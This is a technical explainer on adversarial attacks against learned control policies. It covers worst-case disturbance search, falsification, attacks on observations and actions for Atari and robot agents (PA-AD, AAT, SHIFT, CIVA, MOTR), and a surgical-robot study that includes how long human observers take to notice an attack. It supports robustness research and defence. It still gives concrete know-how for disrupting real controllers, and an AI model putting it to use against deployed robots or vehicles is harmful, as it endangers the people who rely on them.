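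Suppose the run has three steps, starts at x = 1 and costs x(1)² + x(2)² + x(3)². The first guess is no pushes at all, and the adversary then changes each push by a tenth of its gradient:

| t | x(t) with no pushes | p(t) | New push w(t−1) | New x(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.44 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.93 | 0.29 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 1.50 |

The adversary fills in the second column top to bottom and the third bottom to top. The earliest push has the largest gradient because it affects all three states. The first gradient step raises the cost from 2.00 to 6.31. Further steps raise every push to the limit of 1, where the cost is 22.8.

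If the adversary alters the sensor instead, each gradient is multiplied by −0.3, the policy's response to a change in its reading. The first three gradients become −1.33, −0.88 and −0.44, so the adversary should make the sensor readings too low.

The backward pass computes all the gradients with roughly as much computation as a few simulations, whether the sequence has three pushes or 12,000. Nudging the pushes one at a time would take a separate simulation for each. In long runs, the gradients can become very small or very large because the backward pass multiplies by A at every step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks an effect to about 0.00003 of its size, and a factor of 1.2 multiplies it by 83 million. Using only the sign of each gradient avoids this problem of scale, but it doesn't remove the errors that come with a very sensitive simulation.

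The search can also stop at a poor answer. If the first guess in the three-step example is a push of −1 at every step, the state crosses the centre and every gradient is negative. The pushes can't go below −1, so the search stops at a cost of 5.1, less than a quarter of the true maximum. The cost of any sequence the adversary finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case for the simulated plant, not the real one.

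Starting the search from several different guesses helps, but it can still miss the worst case. *Worst-Case Finite-Horizon Analysis of Perturbed LQR via Performance Estimation Problem* (2026) studies errors in the model of a linear plant and pairs this kind of search with an easier, relaxed problem whose answer can't be below the true worst case. When the two answers agree, they give the worst case exactly. Even for five-step runs, though, the relaxed problem often gives only an upper bound, without a perturbation that reaches it.

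### Forward, backward, repeat

Control engineers searched for worst-case signals this way long before anyone attacked neural policies. *An efficient algorithm for performance analysis of nonlinear control systems* (Tierno, Murray and Doyle, 1995) describes a method that also alternates forward and backward simulations but has no step size. The backward simulation runs the adjoint system, which carries the effects on cost back in time as p(t) does. The method then rescales the output of this simulation to the allowed energy and replaces the whole disturbance with it.

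The earlier two-step plant x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), starting at zero with no control, shows how quickly this can converge. Pushes of 1 and 1 give states of 1 and 2. A backward pass gives the second push an effect of 2 and the first an effect of 1 + 2 = 3, so the next pushes are in the ratio 3 to 2. The next two rounds give 8 to 5 and then 21 to 13, or about 1.615. The true worst-case ratio is about 1.618.

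*An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Norms for Finite Horizon, Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Buch, Arcak and Seiler, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the method converges for linear systems, including those whose dynamics change during the run. The estimated gain never falls from one round to the next. Convergence can be very slow if another signal is almost as damaging as the worst one, and stopping early gives only a lower bound on the gain. For a rocket or robot arm that follows a set path, the paper proposes linearising the system along that path, finding the worst signal for the linearised system and trying it on the full nonlinear model. An adversary could do the same with a smooth neural policy.

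For nonlinear systems there is no such guarantee. Tierno (1996), in *A computational approach to nonlinear system analysis*, says the method may not converge and only experiments can show how well it works. Gregory and Tierno, in *A New Approach to Aircraft Robust Performance Analysis*, tried it on a simulated F-16 making a climbing turn, with gusts of up to 50 feet per second and seven uncertain properties of the aircraft. The method found a combination that took the aircraft further off course than any of 1,280 random simulations did, and it took at most a quarter of the time. But in 1999 Ledegang reported very poor convergence on a control law for a Cessna Citation.

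*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* tests a simpler version on a neural policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. It derives the sequence of signs from a linear approximation of the loop, ignoring the rest of the network's behaviour. The adversary could falsify the pole's measured angle by up to 0.07 degrees. Random errors never tilted the pole by more than about 0.07 degrees in a million steps, while the planned sequence tilted it by 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps. The planned errors matched the loop's natural oscillation, which random errors almost never do for long.

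### Searching without gradients

Many simulators don't provide gradients, and collisions can make gradients useless in those that do. Testers then treat the simulator and policy as a black box and search for a disturbance that makes the system fail, which is called falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how often failures occur.

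A search that uses only pass-or-fail results has nothing to guide it until the first failure. The usual remedy, described in the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the subject, is to score how close each run came to breaking the safety rule. If a car must stay within 2.5 metres of the lane centre, a run that reaches 2.4 metres has a margin of 0.1 metres, and one that reaches 1 metre has a margin of 1.5 metres. An ordinary optimiser can then be used to find disturbances that shrink the margin. A simple one draws 1,000 random disturbance sequences, keeps the 50 with the smallest margins, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

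To find plausible failures, a tester can add a scoring term that favours likely disturbances. This suits testing a car against weather and traffic better than testing it against an attacker, who has no reason to choose a likely disturbance.

The computation needed for simulation limits all these methods. Elimelech (2026) notes that failures are especially hard to find when the controller is well trained, and recasts the search as planning a path for a larger system that contains the one under test. Neither a falsification search that finds nothing nor a stalled gradient search shows that the controller is safe, because either may have missed a failure.

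### When the run drifts from the plan

In a timed sequence, the adversary chooses each push for the state it expects at that moment. If noise or a modelling error makes the real run diverge from the expected one, the remaining pushes are aimed at states that no longer occur. For example, a push planned for when a robot stands on one leg may arrive when both feet are on the ground. An adversary that reacts to the current state doesn't have this weakness.

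An error in the starting state enters only once, but a modelling error adds to the drift at every step. If the adversary's model is wrong by 0.05 at each step, the gap between the planned and real states never exceeds 0.5 in a loop that multiplies existing errors by 0.9 per step. In a loop that multiplies them by 1.2, the gap reaches 1.3 after ten steps and 59 after thirty. A plan for the second loop could still be useful for the first few steps, so drift affects short attacks less.

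In a strongly contracting loop, where differences between states die out quickly, the adversary's plan can work even if it assumes the wrong starting state. Under u = −2.1x, suppose the adversary plans its alternating pushes for a plant that starts at x = 1, but the plant starts at −1. The first push opposes the motion instead of reinforcing it, but the plant soon moves in time with the pushes. After thirty steps its swing is 9.5, compared with the planned 9.6.

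Contraction also limits the damage a fixed sequence can do. If a loop halves every deviation at each step, an error in the starting state shrinks to about a thousandth of its size within ten steps, but a constant push of 1 can never move the plant further than 2 from the centre. Fixed sequences are thus most reliable against loops they can harm relatively little.

A stable plant doesn't guarantee that a run with a learned policy will stay close to the plan, because the loop also includes the policy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that even when the effects of disturbances on the plant die out exponentially, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors during a run can exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

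An adversary that expects drift can simulate many runs with different starting states and noise, then average the gradients across them. The resulting sequence of perturbations is a compromise between those runs, like the best fixed pushes in the earlier example with a random start.

A universal pattern is the same at every time step, so it cannot fall out of sync with the run. However, the adversary optimises it on recordings of undisturbed runs, and the policy may encounter observations unlike those in the recordings once the attack begins. Hussenot and colleagues found that their masks still worked in situations missing from the recordings. They suggest that each mask moves nearly all observations into a region where the policy chooses the same action.

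Drift is also small when runs are similar. Tekgul and Marchal point out that Atari episodes differ little from one another. That may explain why a pattern computed from a recording of an earlier game did about as much damage as one computed from the opening frames of the game under attack. They expect the advantage to shrink in less controlled settings.

Repetitive motion, such as walking, helps an adversary in a similar way because the same vulnerable moment keeps returning. But the pushes have to stay in time with the strides. If the robot sets its own rhythm and each stride takes 1% longer than the adversary planned for, the pushes will be half a stride out of step after fifty strides.

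## How are adversaries that react to the state built?

The simplest adversaries that react to the live state are greedy, choosing each perturbation for its immediate effect. Stronger ones choose each perturbation for its effect on the rest of the run, which makes the attack itself a control problem.

### Greedy attacks on each frame

Huang and colleagues' 2017 attack on Atari policies is the standard greedy method. With an L∞ budget ε, the adversary replaces the current observation s with

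ŝ = s + ε·sign(∇L(π(s), a*))

Here a* is the policy's highest-ranked action, and L is a loss that grows as the policy becomes less likely to choose it. The adversary changes each pixel by the full budget in the direction the gradient indicates.

For policies that output continuous actions, such as motor torques, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, propose searching for the allowed observation that changes the action most:

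maximise over ŝ: ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖²

The gradient of this objective is zero at the true observation, where the action hasn't changed yet, so the adversary adds random noise to start the search.

A smaller change of action can do more harm than the largest one. Suppose the scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) has a policy that applies u = −0.3y when the sensor reading y is at most 1.5 in magnitude and u = −0.6y when it is larger. The plant is at x = 1, and the adversary can shift the reading by up to 1. The unperturbed reading gives u = −0.3. Raising the reading to 2 gives u = −1.2, the largest change available, but moves the plant to exactly 0, the designer's target. Lowering the reading to 0 changes the action by only 0.3, but moves the plant to 1.2. If the adversary keeps lowering the reading by 1, the plant reaches 1.38 and then 1.54.

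Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 when the adversary maximised the change in action. But maximising the change in action is sometimes harmful. On a simulated humanoid, it cut the score from 5,271 to 1,140.

A better objective accounts for the consequences of each action. The adversary first learns a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward if the policy takes action a in state s and then runs undisturbed. At each step, it looks for the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest Q. This cut the Walker2d score to 914. However, the adversary still assumes that the attack will stop after the current step.

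### A fork and a bridge

That assumption can lead the adversary to prevent a disaster. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork, where it can earn 10 by crossing a bridge or 5 by taking a detour. Its policy is to take the bridge and drive straight across. The adversary can falsify the camera image at the fork, which sends the robot on the detour, or falsify it once the robot is on the bridge, which makes the robot drive off the edge and earn 0.

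An adversary that uses the undisturbed policy's values rates the bridge at 10 and the detour at 5. It therefore attacks at the fork, and the robot earns 5. A farsighted adversary works backwards:

V(bridge) = min(10, 0) = 0

V(fork) = min(5, V(bridge)) = 0

The adversary passes the fork without perturbing the camera, then perturbs it on the bridge. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small problems of this kind to prove that several common greedy attacks can fail to find the strongest adversary.

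The adversary's best choice depends on its budget. If the false image on the bridge makes the robot fall only 30% of the time, V(bridge) rises to 7 and the adversary does better to attack at the fork and force the detour. In this example, that is true whenever the chance of a fall is below one half.

When the fall is certain, the run is predictable, so a plan fixed in advance would do as much damage as an adversary that reacts to the state. The gain over the greedy attack comes entirely from looking ahead.

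### The adversary's own decision problem

The general method comes from *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019). Once training has ended, the policy is a fixed part of the environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The state is the true state of the plant, the action is the false observation the adversary shows the policy, and the reward is the negative of the controller's reward. An adversary with a different goal can use a different reward. For example, to make the controller waste energy, it could use the square of the controller's action.

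Zhang and colleagues developed this into the state-adversarial Markov decision process. If V(s) is the total reward the controller can still expect from state s under the worst attack, then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

This is the adversary's Bellman equation. B(s) is the set of false observations the budget allows, π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the policy chooses action a when it reads the false observation ŝ, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the plant then moves from its true state s to s′. R is the controller's reward for the step, and the discount factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later rewards less weight.

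The adversary can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the largest error to 1% of its original size.

Zhang and colleagues' example has three states in a ring. The controller can stay where it is or move on to the next state, and it earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The best policy does exactly that, and with γ = 0.99 its total reward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any state. The adversary may show the policy any of the three states. A false reading can only swap "stay" for "move on" or the reverse, so the equations are

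V(1) = min(1 + 0.99V(2), 0.99V(1))

V(2) = min(1 + 0.99V(2), 0.99V(3))

V(3) = min(1 + 0.99V(3), 0.99V(1))

The equations have only one solution, in which all three values are zero, so the attack reduces the reward from 100 to 0. The adversary shows state 2 when the controller is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. A controller that tossed a coin at every step would earn 50 with or without the attack, because its choices don't depend on the reading.

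If the policy has no memory, the adversary's best rule uses only the current state. Two runs that reach the same state by different routes have the same possible futures, so a perturbation that is best in one is also best in the other. Randomising doesn't help the adversary. In a run of fixed length, the best rule may also depend on how many steps remain.

### Training the adversary

A walking robot has too many possible states to list, so in practice the adversary is usually a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Training it doesn't require the policy's weights. Russo and Proutiere trained theirs by feeding the policy false observations and recording the states and rewards that followed.

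In one of their tests, a simulated car lost a point for every step it took to climb a hill. It averaged −103 without an attack, −135 under a greedy gradient attack and −163 under the trained adversary. When the adversary knew the policy and used its gradient to guide exploration during training, the average fell to −174. In Pong, they reduced the image to the positions of the ball and the two bats, and let the adversary move one object by one pixel. After 500 training games, the policy was losing by close to the maximum margin.

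Without that shortcut, the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel, which is a much larger problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) describes an adversary trained to choose the false observation directly, and reports that it was much stronger than earlier attacks on continuous control tasks. When Sun and colleagues tried the same method on Pong images, the policy still won by 20 points, compared with 21 without an attack. Another attack with the same budget made it lose by 21. A tester who used only the direct method would have wrongly concluded that the policy was robust.

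### Choosing the harmful action first

The attack that succeeded in Pong was Sun and colleagues' own method, PA-AD, which has two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the policy's behaviour should change, and an "actor" uses the policy's gradient to find a perturbation that causes the change. For a deterministic policy in an Atari game, the director only has to choose one of at most 18 actions. The actor then adjusts the image until the policy prefers that action, or comes as close as the perturbation budget allows. CopyCAT's stored masks relied on a similar division of work.

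Splitting the problem this way doesn't exclude the strongest attack. For stochastic policies, Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal adversary always pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only needs to search over directions. The proof assumes that the director learns the best strategy and that the actor solves its problem exactly, though in the experiments the actor took a single gradient step.

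The table shows average scores for four simulated robots. Within each row, every attack had the same L∞ budget.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Lowest learned Q | Direct training | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
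| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

In every row, damage increased as attacks took more account of the future, up to direct training. PA-AD did more damage than direct training on three of the four robots. Its lead was largest on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 or 17 for the others. Direct training has the advantage of not needing access to the policy's weights.

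On DQN policies for Atari games, PA-AD needed a budget of 0.0002 to 0.001 of the brightness range. Changes this small, like those of Huang and colleagues, are lost when the image is converted to 8 bits. Looking ahead helped less in some games than in others. In Seaquest, an improved greedy attack left the policy with 2,337 points, almost the same as the 2,304 under PA-AD.

### Perturbing actions instead of observations

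If the adversary can alter the command on its way to the motors, it doesn't need to fool the policy. The Bellman equation keeps its form, but the adversary now minimises over an error δ added to the action, and the plant responds to π(s) + δ. A robot usually has far fewer motors than pixels, so the adversary has far fewer values to choose. An observation attack can produce only actions that the policy would take for some nearby observation, while an action attack can produce any action within the budget.

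However, the controller can counteract the adversary because it still reads the true state. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) point out that a well-trained policy will tend to correct each perturbation at the next step. They studied two simulated robots that drive to a goal, a simple one called Point and a wheeled one called Car. The adversary tried to steer them to a different goal. It needed a working copy of the policy and its environment, or a substitute for them, and trained for 5 million steps.

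One version of the adversary observed the robot's state, the policy's action and the distance to the adversary's goal. A second version observed only the action and the distance. When the two goals were at least 1 unit apart, the second version drove the Point robot to the adversary's goal 11.3 times per 1,000-step episode, compared with 5.9 times for the first. For the Car robot, the figures were 5.2 and 1.5.

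An ideal adversary would have ignored any readings it didn't need. Lee and colleagues suggest that the adversary could already infer enough about the state from the policy's actions, and that the additional readings made learning harder. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only five policies per robot, with large variation between them. Both versions are closed-loop, since the action and the distance are live readings.

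### Using the recent past

A rule based on the current state is enough in theory, but a network that learns from limited data may still benefit from seeing earlier steps. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AAT, an adversary built around a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It reads the states, actions and perturbations from the last 5, 10 and 20 steps and outputs the next perturbation.

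AAT learns from recorded runs in which simpler attacks disturbed the policy. A separate network estimates each perturbation's advantage, which is how much more harm it did than usual in that situation. The transformer learns to produce perturbations that match a given advantage, and during an attack it receives the highest advantage predicted for the current state.

He and colleagues tested AAT on six Atari games, simulated robots and a football game, with an L2 budget. A DQN policy for Breakout scored 356 without an attack. With full knowledge of the policy, AAT cut this to 6.6, compared with 34 for a greedy gradient attack and 46 for PA-AD. An earlier trained attack, TSGE, matched AAT against this policy, at 6.4, but was much weaker against policies trained with two other algorithms. In football, greedy attacks often made players lose control of the ball, while AAT tended to make them pass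 it to the other team.

The greedy attack outperformed PA-AD, which shows that a method with an optimal formulation can still do worse than a simpler one after training. It is unclear how much of AAT's success comes from its use of history, because adding the longer windows to the 5-step one improved the attack but also made the network larger. History could matter for another reason in Atari, where a policy usually takes several frames as input. If the adversary altered an earlier frame that is still in that input, the current screen alone doesn't show everything the policy will act on.

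### Changing what the image shows

The attacks described so far add small errors to an observation. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead replace the whole frame with a realistic false one. Their method, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They train it on undisturbed runs to predict the next frame from the previous four steps. During an attack, the adversary steers generation toward frames that make the policy choose actions with a low Q, while a second network keeps the image realistic.

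In a driving simulator, one version, SHIFT-O, follows the car's true history and removes pedestrians from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, follows the history of false frames, so the policy sees a consistent but false journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. The table gives average scores for DQN policies when SHIFT attacked at every step and when it attacked only at steps with a large gap between the best and worst actions, up to a quarter of all steps.

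| Task | No attack | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, a quarter | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 | 55.0 | −318 | −326 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

SHIFT-I loses little when it attacks less often because it keeps showing imaginary frames between attacks, so a "quarter" understates how often it alters what the controller sees. These scores can't be compared with PA-AD's because SHIFT doesn't limit how far a pixel may change. SHIFT suits an intruder who controls the entire video stream, and a single true frame could expose SHIFT-I's false sequence.

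SHIFT reacts to the live run but only partly looks ahead. It uses the Q values of the undisturbed policy, so it could make the same mistake at the fork as the greedy adversary. One diffusion model works against many policies for the same task, but each new environment needs its own model.

### Deadlines, training and memory

A reacting adversary has to finish its calculation before the controller's next step. In the overcorrecting loop x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t), the most harmful push has the opposite sign to x. From x = 5, a push of −1 takes the plant to −5.5 instead of −4.5. But if the adversary applies the same rule to the reading from one step earlier, when x was negative, it pushes by +1 and the plant moves only to −3.5. An adversary that knows about the delay can compensate by predicting the current state, but this requires a good model.

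Trained networks respond quickly, and AAT takes 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per perturbation. Diffusion models normally refine an image over many passes, so SHIFT uses a variant with fewer passes in order to run in real time.

Training can be a larger obstacle. On a physical robot that takes 20 control steps per second, Lee and colleagues' 5 million steps would take almost three days of continuous running, and the robot would be driven off course for much of that time. AAT's training sets contained 20,000 runs, and the strength of its attack depended on their quality. In Seaquest, a DQN policy scored 2,385 without an attack. AAT cut the score to about 360 when trained on runs in which a gradient attack had already removed more than 80% of the reward, but only to 2,326 when trained on runs with random perturbations.

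Training on a substitute policy weakens the attack. In Breakout, using a substitute raised the DQN policy's score from 6.6 to 28 under AAT and from 34 to 118 under the greedy gradient attack. Lee and colleagues expect that an adversary would also need retraining if the controller changed significantly. Small differences may matter less, since Russo and Proutiere found that an attack trained on one policy worked about as well on others trained for the same task.

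A policy with memory makes the adversary's problem larger. For example, suppose a car brakes only after two consecutive readings show an obstacle. One false reading won't stop it on an empty road, but a second one immediately afterward will. The best perturbation therefore depends on the policy's memory as well as the plant's state, and the Bellman equation has to include both. An adversary with the policy's weights and past readings can simulate the memory, but one without the weights has to infer what it needs from the history of the run.

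Zhang and Chen found that policies with memory can be more robust, and Russo and Proutiere found them harder to attack in tasks with a few discrete actions. Memory may help a policy recognise a false reading by comparing it with earlier ones. But Russo and Proutiere's adversary chose each false observation from the plant's current state alone, which isn't always enough against a policy with memory. Some of the robustness they measured may therefore be due to a weaker attack.

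## Which kind of adversary does more damage in tests?

Adversaries that respond to the live state have usually done more damage in tests than perturbations fixed beforehand, though in a few tests a fixed perturbation did more damage than most of the responsive ones. Almost every test compares a responsive attack with a constant pattern, a simple wave or an untuned push, so the attacks differ in much more than whether they respond to the live state.

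### A surgical robot under three attacks

Jin and colleagues made the most direct comparison on real hardware, with 620 trials on a da Vinci research robot. They tested three kinds of policy: ACT (which uses a transformer to predict short series of actions), Diffusion Policy, and π0 (a vision-language-action model). The attacker altered the camera image with either a fixed universal pattern or a perturbation computed from each frame, using gradient search or a trained generator. The table shows how many trials out of ten the robot completed when the attacker aimed only to disrupt it.

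| Condition | Foam, ACT | Foam, Diffusion | Foam, π0 | Needle, ACT | Needle, Diffusion | Needle, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed pattern | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot never completed a task under either reacting attack. It completed 17 of 60 trials under the fixed pattern, compared with 43 without an attack. Random noise that was about as hard to see had almost no effect. Needle insertion was easier to disrupt than moving the foam because a small error in direction is enough to misalign the needle.

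Each condition had only ten trials. If the fixed pattern had no effect on ACT in the foam task, a difference as large as nine successes against six would still turn up about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). If the reacting attacks were no more damaging than the fixed pattern, a difference as large as six successes against none would turn up about 1% of the time, so their lead on that task is fairly secure. Against π0 in the foam task, the reacting attacks could not do more damage than the fixed pattern, which had already reduced successes to zero.

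The generator also had a looser limit on the size of its changes. Jin and colleagues set a hard limit for the fixed pattern and the gradient attack, but they only penalised the generator when its changes stopped looking like an ordinary shift in brightness, contrast or gamma. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the generator's disruptive attacks in the foam task scored 0.68 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for the other two methods.

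This difference matters most in a second set of trials, where the attacker tried to steer one wrist joint in a chosen direction. In the foam task, the generator shifted the joint's motion by 1.9% to 4.6% per step in the intended direction, compared with 0.2% to 0.7% for the fixed pattern. The gradient attack shifted it by 0.8% against ACT and slightly the wrong way against the other two policies, although it had access to every frame. Access to the live image was evidently not enough to steer the robot within the tight limit.

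The fixed pattern took 0.1 milliseconds per frame and the generator took at most about 20. The gradient attack sometimes took more than five seconds and visibly slowed the video. This suggests that the robot waited for each altered frame, which a real intruder might not be able to arrange, so the zeros in the table probably overstate how effective this attack would be in practice.

The slowdown also made the gradient attack easier to notice. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they noticed the gradient attack after 1.8 seconds, the generator after 5.2 and the fixed pattern after 6.3, so a human supervisor would have let the fixed pattern run the longest. By then the gripper had strayed 12.1, 43.4 and 11.7 millimetres from its normal path, or roughly 7, 8 and 2 millimetres per second, respectively.

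Jin and colleagues then tried two defences with ACT on the foam task. Compressing each image as a JPEG raised the policy's successes from six to eight out of ten under the fixed pattern and from zero to three under the gradient attack, but they stayed at zero under the generator. Compression rounds away small changes to individual pixels but preserves a change in brightness across the whole image, so the generator's attack may have still worked after compression more because of its looser limit than because it can react. The other defence was to train the policy on attacked images, but the retrained policy succeeded only three times in ten without any attack, three times under the fixed pattern, twice under the gradient attack and never under the generator.

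### Policies that remember

A fixed pattern can do more damage when the policy has a long memory. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that chooses its actions from an internal state it updates with every frame. They tested one fixed pattern, built with Tekgul and Marchal's method, and five reacting attacks. All six could change each pixel by up to 24 of its 255 brightness levels. The tasks were a simulated walker, Pong, and Crafter, a survival game that rewards a player for each new achievement. The table shows the share of reward each attack removed, averaged over five runs.

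| Attack | Walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 23% | 14% | 30% |
| Largest change of action (greedy) | 2% | 67% | 20% |
| Largest gap between action distributions (greedy) | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest action value, with a penalty for implausible images | 17% | 24% | 20% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| CIVA | 26% | 86% | 30% |

The fixed pattern did more damage than four of the five reacting attacks on the walking task and tied for first place in Crafter, but came second to last in Pong. The Pong percentages make the damage look larger than it was. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the agent won by 21 without an attack, by 18 under the fixed pattern, and still won by 3 under CIVA, the strongest attack.

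Wang and colleagues attribute the weak greedy result on the walking task to the policy's memory, which dilutes perturbations computed one frame at a time. Suppose a policy's memory keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step and takes one tenth from the new reading. If the adversary adds a constant error of 1 to every reading, as a fixed pattern would, the error in the memory also approaches 1. If the error flips between 1 and −1, the memory is off by only about 0.05. With signs chosen at random, the typical error is about 0.23. A greedy attack doesn't choose its signs at random, but its objective doesn't require each frame's perturbation to agree with the last, so much of its effect can cancel out.

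CIVA is meant to combine that consistency with the ability to react. It uses the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Before the attack, the adversary records 600 frames of normal play and finds, for each one, a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate. It then extracts the 32 full-image patterns that best summarise those perturbations. For each new frame during the run, it takes eight gradient steps to choose how much of each pattern to add. To smooth the result, it combines three quarters of the previous mixture with one quarter of the new one.

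On the walking task, the full attack did 26% damage. The damage fell to 13% when the attack searched all 12,288 pixel values separately for each frame, without the shared patterns or the smoothing, and to 7% when it used 32 random patterns. Removing only the smoothing left the damage at 27%, so the smoothing made the attack less visible without making it stronger.

CIVA, the most damaging reacting attack on the walking task, was close to a fixed pattern. It changed each pixel's perturbation by an average of 0.65 brightness levels from one frame to the next, while the other reacting attacks changed it by 9 to 20. Its lead over the truly fixed pattern was three percentage points, which is too small to tell from five runs which is stronger. Freezing CIVA's perturbation partway through a run would show how much of its damage depends on continuing to react.

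Pong doesn't fit the dilution account as well, because the greedy attack did nearly five times as much damage there as the fixed pattern. One plausible reason is that a point in Pong can depend on a few frames just before the ball arrives, when a brief error can't be undone, whereas a walker has many steps to recover its balance. The agent's memory may also have protected it against the fixed pattern. Tekgul and Marchal's patterns, with a budget of 0.01 of the brightness range, ruined almost every Atari policy they tested, and those policies saw only a few recent frames. Here the agent lost three points under a budget more than nine times as large. Wang and colleagues' version of the pattern may also have been weaker.

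### Pushes on the plant

Forces are easier to compare than image changes because their effect doesn't depend on how a network reads a picture. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, ran an early controlled test with a disturbance generator called MOTR. It knows the plant's equations and the cost being charged to the controller, but treats the controller as a black box and learns how to disturb it within a single run. At each step, the generator does the following:

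1. It pushes with a weighted sum of the controller's last H actions, w(t) = M₁u(t−1) + … + M_H u(t−H).
2. It observes the controller's new action, the new state and the cost.
3. It works out what the recent cost would have been under any other choice of weights, supposing that the controller had taken the same actions.
4. It adds this to a running total for the whole run so far, along with a random term that keeps the choice of weights from jumping about.
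5. It finds the weights with the highest total, within a size limit, and uses them for the next push.

The last step looks hard, because maximising a cost is generally much harder than minimising one. It is manageable here because the plant is linear and the cost quadratic. Suppose there is only one weight, M, between −1 and 1, and the two states recorded so far would have been 1 + 2M and 1 − M. The total cost is then

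(1 + 2M)² + (1 − M)² = 2 + 2M + 5M²

This is a parabola that opens upward, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Its value is 9 at M = 1 and 5 at M = −1, so the generator chooses M = 1. With many weights the total is still quadratic, and there is an efficient exact method for maximising a quadratic over a ball (the trust region problem).

Ghai and colleagues prove that the generator does less damage than the best fixed set of weights by an amount that grows only as √T over T steps. This is a bound on ordinary regret, which holds the controller's recorded actions constant even though different weights would have led to different actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari pointed out this weakness.

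The test used 11 random linear plants with four state variables each, ten starting states per plant and runs of 200 steps. All disturbances had the same size at each step except the Gaussian noise, which was slightly larger on average. The three controllers were LQR, an H-infinity controller and GPC, which adapts to disturbances. Scores are average costs, scaled so that the most damaging disturbance against each controller scores 1.

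| Disturbance | LQR | GPC | H-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same kind of rule, learned by simple gradient steps | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case rule from the H-infinity game | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Random directions | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The first three disturbances react to the run and the last three don't. Reacting appears to nearly double the damage against LQR and GPC, but the sine waves are weak representatives of fixed disturbances because Ghai and colleagues chose their frequency and phase to suit the plant without its controller. In the scalar plant, for example, the most harmful wave without a controller is the slowest one, a constant push, which does little against the overcorrecting policy u = −2.1x.

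The simulated plants also had no noise of their own, so by the equivalence result, replaying MOTR's pushes from the same start would have done exactly as much damage as MOTR did live. The gap between 0.56 and 1 therefore measures how far the sine wave fell short of the best prepared sequence, not the value of watching the plant. MOTR nearly tied with the H-infinity rule partly because the version tested started from that rule and learned a correction to it.

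In a second experiment, the generators chose the wind for a simulated drone, updating it four times a second. The H-infinity rule did nearly as well as MOTR against the simulator's own controller. Against PX4, a widely used autopilot that partly adapted to the constant updrafts and downdrafts, the H-infinity rule lost much of its effect, while MOTR remained effective. Both disturbances are closed-loop, so the difference between them shows the value of learning about an unfamiliar controller during the run.

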